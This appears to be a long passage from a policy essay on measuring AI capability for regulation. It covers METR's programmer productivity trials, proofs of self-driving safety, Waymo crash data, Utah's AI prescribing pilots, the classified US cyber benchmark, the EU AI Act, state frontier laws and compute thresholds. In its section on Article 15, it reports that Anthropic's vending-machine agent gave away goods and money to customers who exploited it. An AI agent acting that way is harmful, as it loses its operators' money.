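Asking users whether a system helps them is much cheaper than running a trial, but their answers can be badly wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons. In it, 16 programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they had known for an average of five years, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval: 2% to 39% longer).

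That result is now out of date, since the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. In August 2025, METR started a second experiment with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that ten programmers from the first study took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

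METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves one hour on six of them and eight hours on the other four, so it cuts the total from 100 hours to 62. If the programmer holds back those four tasks, the measured saving will be 10% instead of 38%.

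Other problems included a cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off, and programmers who ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. But the main difficulty will affect any regulator who tests a popular product, because fewer people will agree to do without it as it becomes more useful. METR is considering giving everyone the same fixed tasks. That would stop programmers from holding tasks back, but METR would then have to choose tasks that represent the programmers' real work.

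### How many miles show that a car is safe

Once a product is in use, a regulator can count the harm it does. For deaths on the road, this takes a very long time. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, worked out how far a self-driving car would have to go without killing anyone to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers, who cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. If r is the death rate per mile, then

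chance of no deaths in n miles ≈ e^(−rn)

For 95% confidence, a car that only just matches the human rate must have no more than a 5% chance of passing the test. Since e^(−3) is about 5%, rn has to be about 3, so n is 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one person died during the test, the distance needed would rise to about 435 million miles.

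Showing that a car is safer than human drivers is even harder. If the car's true death rate were 20% lower, a regulator would need more than 10 billion miles of driving to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot show that a car is safe enough before it goes on sale.

### Driverless taxis and human drivers

By June 2026, taxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. That is almost the distance required by the calculation, but that distance is enough only if nobody has died. The American death rate includes deaths on motorways and country roads, so it is the wrong comparison for taxis that work mainly on city streets.

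Non-fatal crashes are much more common than fatal ones, so they can be compared sooner. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares Waymo's taxis with human drivers. It was written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Between 2021 and 2024, the taxis drove about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They were in 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (95% interval: 60% to 75%). None of the taxis' crashes were fatal, but human drivers would have been in only about one fatal crash over the same distance, so this is weak evidence about deaths.

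To calculate the human crash rate, Teoh and colleagues used police records from the same urban areas and roughly the same years. They left out motorways, where the driverless taxis did not yet go, but could not match the time of day or the particular streets. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The taxis probably spent more of their time on slow streets than human drivers did, although nobody has the mileage figures to confirm it.

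Deciding what counts as a crash was harder. Waymo had to report almost any contact to the federal government, while human drivers don't report about half of their crashes to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They kept 64 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes, including 39 doubtful ones. The rate would have been 0.5 crashes per million miles if they had counted only the 25 clear cases, and 7.4, well above the human rate, if they had counted all 372. This method would not pass the Chrysler court's test for objectivity, because the result depends on three people's opinions, but ignoring the difference in reporting would have been much worse.

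In its own published comparison, Waymo handles the problem differently. It mainly compares crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag. It raises the human injury-crash rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. It also adjusts the human rate to reflect the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes.

| Injury crashes | IIHS | Waymo |
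|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 50 million, to 2024 | 271.3 million, to June 2026 |
| Waymo's rate per million miles | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Human rate per million miles | 1.49 | 3.77 |
| Reduction | 81% | 82% |
| Human rate in San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 |

The two human rates for San Francisco differ by a factor of five, yet the overall reductions are almost the same. A regulator could therefore rely on the finding that Waymo's taxis have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but should be wary of a fixed limit, such as one injury crash per million miles. Waymo's taxis would meet that limit by either count, but their rate is 0.28 or 0.67 depending on the counting rules.

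Waymo reports a 95% reduction in crashes causing serious injury or death, based on about three crashes where the human rate would predict 58. Allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction is probably at least 85% if the human rate is right.

Some of the difference in injuries arises because taxis often drive with nobody inside to be hurt. Of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept, 31 involved an empty taxi. The human rate also includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. An insurance study over 25.3 million miles accounted for the age of the cars by comparing Waymo with people driving the newest models. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. Nobody has made a similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers,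 because nobody knows how many miles they drive. So these records can show that roads are safer with the taxis than with average drivers, but not that a taxi matches the "careful and competent" driver of British law.

Waymo's results don't carry over to other companies or to snow, which is rare in the cities where its taxis were driving. Teoh and colleagues found 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise, a rival that stopped its driverless service in 2023, but couldn't calculate a crash rate because Cruise had not published its mileage.

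An incident rate can mislead if the incidents and the miles come from different places. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides self-driving incidents from several places by the miles driven in California and gets 1.67 per million miles, close to a human crash rate of 2.1. The paper rightly urges caution, since the incidents include near misses and many happened outside California. For a chatbot, the equivalent of miles would be the number of requests for a certain kind of help, which usually only the developer can count.

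### Approval in stages

A regulator can also release a product gradually and relax supervision as its record grows. In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which Nolla Health's AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults who haven't seen a doctor. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains that the system uses facial images and structured clinical data, and can choose only from treatments approved in advance. The system doesn't prescribe pills or treat severe acne.

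For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, with 500 patients, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards, every day. In the third stage, a physician checks a sample each week.

The first stage lets Utah observe the system with real patients while a physician can still stop its mistakes. Nolla says that clinicians had already agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases, so a physician might disagree with about three or four of the first 100. Some of these disagreements will be differences in preference and others will be errors. A physician who sees the system's choice first may tend to accept it, so Utah could learn more by having the physician choose a treatment beforehand.

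A hundred patients can reveal common errors but not rare ones. If none of the 100 receives a harmful prescription, the true rate is probably below 3%, and if none of the 600 patients in the first two stages does, it is probably below 0.5%. A mistake that harms one patient in 1,000 would more likely than not go unseen among those 600. Weekly samples could miss it too. If the system later treats 10,000 people and harms ten of them, a physician who checks a random tenth of the prescriptions has a 35% chance of seeing none of the ten. The physician also won't learn of a rash that appears two weeks after the review unless the patient reports it.

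These are reasonable risks for acne creams, since most of the harm would be mild and patients can stop using the creams. A regulator using this approach should also decide in advance how many errors, and of what kind, would keep a system from moving to the next stage, because the numbers 100 and 500 are not pass marks.

Utah's earlier pilot involved more serious medicines. Since January 2026 an AI system from the company Doctronic has renewed prescriptions for 192 drugs, including some for diabetes and depression. Physicians were to check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In April the state's medical licensing board urged Utah to suspend the pilot, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory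 Sandbox Program*. The firm also notes that the incidents reported so far posed at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk to patients. That is encouraging but can't settle the dispute, because even if none of the 1,250 patients had a serious incident, the true rate of serious harm could still be one in 500.

A state pilot also doesn't replace federal approval. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She also asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission.

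### When a regulator can't wait for a record

Even a good record describes past performance. Teoh and colleagues published their study in July 2026, but their data ended in December 2024. In the 18 months to June 2026, Waymo's taxis drove more than four times as far as they had during the whole study period.

Adding up several years of driving also mixes different versions of the software. At Waymo's average pace over those 18 months, about 12 million miles a month, a single version would need almost two years to cover 275 million miles. Injury crashes would allow a much earlier assessment because they are more frequent. By Waymo's figures, human drivers would have about 46 of them over 12 million miles. A regulator could judge each new version by its injury crashes and infer its death rate, but the inference holds only if the version's crashes are fatal about as often as human drivers' crashes.

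Waiting for a record makes much less sense under a capability threshold, because the harm the regulator wants to prevent would itself be the evidence. The record would also be incomplete, since criminals don't report their successes and a company that suffers a break-in may never learn whether the intruder used AI. For the worst harms, a regulator would learn little even from a perfect record. If the yearly risk of people causing a major epidemic were 0.3%, the median estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the chance of a decade without one would be 97%. At 1.5%, the estimate with more capable language models, the chance would still be 86%, so ten years without one would hardly help a regulator tell which estimate was right.

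A regulator therefore needs evidence from harmless substitutes, such as the virus in Hong and colleagues' trial or a simulated company network. These substitutes leave out part of the real task. Hong and colleagues simplified some of the steps and supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. A novice who succeeded in the trial might still fail outside it, and no experiment could safely measure how often that would happen.

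## Rules that already depend on measured ability

The US federal government, the European Union and the states of California, New York and Illinois have already adopted rules that depend on what an AI model can do, or on a proxy that is easier to measure. The usual proxy is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The table applies the five questions from the driving test to the main rules.

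| | Executive Order 14409 (US) | AI Act, Article 51 (EU) | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI models, including ones under development | General-purpose AI models | General-purpose models, with most duties on large developers |
| Ability | "Advanced cyber capabilities" | Matching the most advanced models | Capabilities the developer thinks could cause a catastrophe |
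| Environments | Classified | Not specified | Developer's choice |
| Test conditions | Classified | Described in a voluntary code | Developer's choice |
| Pass mark | Classified | Presumed met above 10²⁵ training operations | Duties start above 10²⁶ operations; the developer sets the danger levels |

### A classified benchmark for hacking

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced how well its Mythos model could hack. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under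 the order, the NSA's director determines whether a model meets that threshold.

The agencies had to design a voluntary framework in which being covered has no automatic consequences for a model. A developer can ask whether a model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps to choose these partners.

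The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was finished. It did not publish the document or the testing metrics (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*), and it would not disclose who had seen the framework (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information.

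An outsider therefore knows roughly which ability the government measures and almost nothing else. Even that ability is vague, because "advanced cyber capabilities" could mean finding flaws in software, turning known flaws into attacks, or taking over a whole network. GPT-5.6 Sol did very well in one company's network simulations but never succeeded on Zero Energy, so whether it is covered could depend on which test the agencies use.

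The 30-day window looks long enough to run existing tests but is much too short to build a new range like Zero Energy, which took AISI five months. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, a collection of comments from the research group Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Theo Bearman warns that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach conclusions in the time companies gave them. He also objects that the order covers only hacking, though a model could become dangerous in biology first. Joe O'Brien adds that companies use their strongest models internally, sometimes without releasing them, and wants the benchmark to cover those too.

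The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short.

### How much of the test needs to be secret

There are good reasons to keep the test tasks secret. A published set of attacks could teach criminals how to carry them out. Publication would also lead to contamination and make it easier for a developer to train its model to fail those tasks.

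These reasons apply more to the tasks and their solutions than to the rest of the standard. AISI keeps its narrow tasks private but publishes success rates and token budgets. DVSA discourages apps that offer test routes but publishes its marking rules. The American agencies could likewise publish the kinds of attack they test, the computing budget, the number of attempts and the success rate that makes a model "covered".

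The success rate is the hardest of these to decide. Developers who knew it could aim to stay just below it, but without it they can't plan their safeguards or release dates. The order partly deals with this by letting developers ask about a model during development and having the agencies share assessments "as appropriate". Companies that take part may therefore know far more than the public. Independent researchers, who might notice a mistake in the test, are the most clearly shut out.

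In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu makes the related criticism that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. The order's wording leaves some doubt about whether the director sets the standard. Three agencies develop the benchmark together, and "such a determination" could refer to the threshold or to the designation of a particular model. Rosen and O'Brien take it to mean the designation. Under either reading, the NSA helps develop the benchmark, and its director makes the final decision on the threshold or the designation.

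Liu's remedy is to have federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations. These centres do not take money from AI developers, and they already have secure buildings and suitable staff. The agencies would keep the final decision. The extra assessment would take time and money, but it would let a second laboratory repeat a secret measurement. Secrecy otherwise makes that the hardest part of the Chrysler test to meet. The assessment could also catch setup mistakes like the one that gave models extra access on Zero Energy.

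The centres would be more independent of the companies than of the government. Liu would have the Department of Defense choose them, and the NSA is part of that department. The centres could probably tell the department that a benchmark was broken, but it is less clear that they would resist pressure to favour one company.

### The June export controls

Section 3 ends by stating that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing of AI models. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that they returned on 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to start with a limited preview. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration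 had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

Critics concluded that the United States now licenses AI models in practice. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner of the liberal Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI could hardly treat the government's request as optional after seeing what had just happened to Anthropic. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) likewise describes the order as establishing "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

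The other side can point out that the order creates no licence and that OpenAI agreed to the request. The Congressional Research Service describes the order's aim as voluntary oversight short of formal licensing. Conner himself accepts that a government may need to act against a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The disagreement depends mainly on what would happen to a company that refused. Nobody outside the government knows, although the export controls give companies a reason to be cautious.

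The government cannot have based its actions in June on the finished framework, because the agencies had until 1 August to produce it. The government may have had good test results for Mythos and GPT-5.6. But no developer could have known beforehand which results would lead to a restriction or lift one, so this was not the kind of objective standard Lea had in mind.

Since August the agencies have presumably had a threshold, but outsiders cannot check whether they apply it equally to every company. This matters more than usual because the administration is also fighting Anthropic in court over the company's designation as a "supply chain risk". Conner worries that a president could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's. This abuse is hypothetical, and a published threshold would not prevent it, but would make it much easier to detect. The order also gives developers no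 right they could enforce in court. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with mandatory disclosure and review by judges.

### "High-impact capabilities" in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. Under Article 51, a model falls into the strictest class, models "with systemic risk", if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission, the EU's executive, can establish that a model has them using "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", but Article 51 does not name a benchmark or a score.

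This pass mark is relative, so it rises whenever the best models improve. That makes sense for finding the least understood models, but less sense for containing a particular danger. A model that can take over a small company's network can still do so after another model becomes able to take over a large one, even though the first no longer matches the most advanced models.

Article 51 also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching this level, or of learning that it will. The developer may contest the classification by arguing that, because of its specific characteristics, the model exceptionally does not present systemic risks. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the class.

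A rebuttal of this kind needs evidence that the model lacks dangerous abilities, which failed test runs alone do not provide. The Commission could reasonably ask for further training on correct demonstrations, or for an outside laboratory to repeat the tests with a larger budget. A developer can argue its case more easily from the model's design, such as when a model only transcribes speech, although such a model may be too specialised to count as general-purpose.

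The Commission can also add a model that used less computing power, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists what it should consider, including benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure and add benchmarks through delegated acts, a type of secondary law that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. The Commission therefore uses computing power to select which models to look at first, and can then add or remove models based on evidence about their ability.

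The duties on these models have applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### What the Code of Practice requires of a test

The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art protocols. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet these requirements. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, which is voluntary, but Meta refused.

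Companies that sign the Code must examine at least four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Code is much more specific about test conditions than any of the American rules. Testers should try as hard to bring out an ability as a realistic misuser could, with the software and tools the developer expects people to use. Under this rule, a company that tested hacking with a budget of 2.5 million tokens would have to explain why an attacker could not use 50 million. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

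The Code lets each company set its own pass mark. Each must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached, and must decide what level of risk is acceptable. Two companies could set different limits on hacking ability and both comply. The required safety margins do not remove this difference, because each company measures its margin from its own limit.

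There is a case for allowing this, since the companies know most about their models and the experts in Murray and colleagues' study could not agree on a line either. But Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) warn in *Regulating AI Agents* that giving developers so much discretion, together with industry's role in writing technical standards, could weaken the limits on AI agents. They also doubt that governments have the money and expertise to supervise the process. A regulator could reduce the problem by publishing the companies' tiers side by side and asking the company with the most permissive tier to defend it.

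### Accuracy when there is no single right answer

The EU also sets a minimum standard for "high-risk" systems, which are mainly systems for sensitive uses, such as education or the courts, and safety components of regulated products. Article 15 of the AI Act requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Developers must state how accurate their system is and how they measured this, but Article 15 does not set a minimum figure. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has postponed them until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

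Article 15 applies to systems, while Article 51 applies to models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* calls this distinction "somewhat artificial". In the Act, a model is a component, and a system is a particular setup that uses it. The distinction makes sense when one company sells a finished product built on another's model. It works less well for an agent whose user can connect it to a new tool at any time, because the user may then be running a system that nobody has tested.

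Accuracy is easy to define for IDx-DR because it answers one question that expert readers can also answer. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that accuracy and consistency are poor measures of an agent's performance. They illustrate their concern with a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model manage a vending machine in the company's office, where it had to choose stock, set prices and make a profit. Claude found suppliers for drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave large discounts to people who asked, and offered to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer.

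Marking each of Claude's decisions as right or wrong would not show how well it ran the shop. Suppose an agent makes 50 decisions in a job and gets each one right 99% of the time. If any mistake ruins the job, the agent will finish about 61% of jobs (0.99⁵⁰). If it notices and repairs most of its mistakes, it may finish nearly every job. Its developer could truthfully declare 99% accuracy in both cases.

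Consistency is also hard to define. An agent that charges every customer the same price is consistent, even if it keeps that price after the supplier's costs have doubled. Two runs may reach the same profit through different steps. A regulator would do better to test whether the agent reaches the goal consistently, and let the steps vary.

According to Gardhouse and colleagues, robustness comes closest to what matters, but it is difficult to achieve. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, performance in its own offices improved substantially. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A test in Anthropic's offices would have been a poor guide to performance at the newspaper, probably because the customers behaved differently.

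A vending machine is unlikely to count as high-risk, so Article 15 would not have prevented this. The same problem will arise with agents that help to run a school or a court. Their developers could declare the agents' success rate on complete tasks, the share of mistakes they correct, and their worst loss in trials where some people try to exploit them. Article 15 doesn't prescribe a metric, so developers could declare either these measures or the 99% figure.

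### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have laws on "frontier models", the most advanced general-purpose models. All three laws cover models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Most of the duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The laws are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

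None of these triggers measures ability. Ability is considered afterwards, when a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The laws define that risk as a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving, for example, a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

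So the legislators defined the harm and let each developer decide which test score indicates it. But they made that decision binding. A large developer in California that fails to comply with its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

This gives developers a mixed incentive. A company is easier to catch breaking a precise framework than a promise to take "appropriate" measures. The maximum penalty is also small, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. But customers, journalists and rival companies can read the framework, and a developer that weakens it must publish the change with a justification within 30 days. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make.

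The states differ mainly in who checks the developers.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Who receives safety reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Required outside audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
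| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

All three require the developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators and summarise its test results when it releases a model. No state agency has to repeat the tests. California's bill originally required independent audits from 2030, but this requirement was removed to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly (2025). New York's office can make further rules about reporting and publication, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so it could ask for more detail about test conditions.

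Illinois requires a compliance audit. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and no financial interest in the developer, and must report whether the developer has substantially followed its framework and the law. An auditor could find that a company skipped a test it had promised to run. But if the company ran the test with too small a token budget, and its framework allowed that, the auditor could report full compliance.

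The state will see less than the auditor does, because the developer can redact the report to protect trade secrets or security before sending it to officials. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. Officials can't judge the result without reading the test conditions. Some redaction is sensible in a report on hacking or biology, but officials could easily keep such a report confidential themselves.

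Defenders of these laws don't expect them to work as ability standards. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Ziosi and colleagues say California's law is meant to generate evidence for future policy, following the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). This is a fair defence of starting with transparency, but it holds only if developers describe their tests in enough detail for somebody to compare them.

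### Why legislators count operations

Computing power has a practical advantage over any test of ability, which is that a developer can calculate it before training begins. A common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each token of training text, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to adjust the parameters. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That total is above the EU's threshold and below the American states' threshold.

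An outsider can roughly check the calculation. 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second need about 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. A company without access to that many chips, or to the electricity to run them, is unlikely to have crossed the threshold in a month.

California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider three qualities that legislators wanted in a trigger: whether developers can tell beforehand that the law will cover them, whether the determination is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. A test of hacking ability does badly on all three because nobody can run it until the model exists, and its result depends on tools, budgets and the tester's skill.

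Computing power is also somewhat related to ability, because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable when developers used similar methods. Few companies can afford that much, so the rule doesn't affect most of the industry. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

### Where the count goes wrong

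The computing power needed for a given ability falls as methods improve, so a fixed threshold can cover too few models. If the operations needed halve every year, a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025 could be matched in 2027 with 7.5 × 10²⁵, and the newer model's developer would have no duties under the three state laws. The same threshold can also cover too many models, because the largest training runs keep growing and more models exceed it without being at the frontier.

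Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes this worse. The new model can gain much of the stronger model's ability with a small fraction of the computing power. New York's original bill also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended law dropped that provision when it adopted California's definition.

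A training count also doesn't measure gains in ability after training. The larger token budgets in AISI's hacking tests greatly lengthened the models' time horizons without extra training, so a rule based on training operations would treat the models the same with either budget. Better software around a model can have a similar effect. A specialised model may need far less training to be dangerous in one field, such as biology, than a general model needs to be good at everything.

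The count can also catch harmless models, since a developer might use 10²⁶ operations inefficiently and end up with a mediocre model. In the EU, the developer could try to rebut the classification, and the Commission can add a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. The American laws have no equivalent of either procedure. California's Department of Technology can only make recommendations to the legislature, and according to the California State Assembly, legislators removed a power for the attorney general to adjust one of the definitions.

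The Institute for Law & AI treats compute thresholds as one of several "proxy terms" in AI law that legislators can misspecify, producing a rule that doesn't do what they intended. Most proposed remedies replace one proxy with another. A Michigan bill would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. That would cover an expensive distilled model, but the figures would need updating as prices changed.

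Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that these laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. No one would then have to decide whether an update makes a new model, and the law could easily include models that a company uses only internally. But it would miss a small company with a dangerous model. The California legislature accepted the same weakness in its revenue threshold, writing that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

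These errors matter less if the proxy is used only to decide who has to run tests. The developer of a mediocre model that crosses 10²⁶ operations would then have to run some unnecessary tests, but could still release the model, which it could not do if the same threshold were used to decide who may release one. Missing a dangerous model is serious in both cases, so the EU's power to bring such a model under the rules is worth copying. A state could do this by requiring a smaller developer to run the full tests if its model matched a covered model on an agreed set of inexpensive tests.

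### Thresholds that companies write for themselves

The state laws and the Code of Practice let developers set the danger levels, so the most specific public thresholds are in the companies' own policies. OpenAI's is the clearest case because two of its models have reached the top level for hacking. Under the April 2025 version of its framework, a model rated "High" needs safeguards before release, and a model rated "Critical" also needs them during development, when it could already be stolen or misbehave inside the company.

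OpenAI's definition of "Critical", which refers to novel attacks on hardened targets, describes the ability better than Article 51 does. But it does not specify a number of attempts, a budget or a success rate, so people at OpenAI have to weigh the evidence. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide.

OpenAI accepted that both Astra models had reached its threshold rather than finding reasons why they fell just short. This is some evidence that a company will apply its threshold even when doing so brings extra work and bad publicity. But it is only one company's decision, and OpenAI still released the models, so the public depends on their safeguards.

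OpenAI can also change the rule. The 2025 version allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI understandably doesn't want to fall behind a careless rival, but this means the least careful developer could influence everyone's standard. California's law would require OpenAI to publish a material change and its reasons, but not to get anyone's approval.

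A company's threshold also binds only that company. If another developer trained a model with the same hacking ability and let anyone download it, OpenAI's safeguards would not affect how people used that model. California would not require that developer to set a threshold if its revenue was below $500 million.
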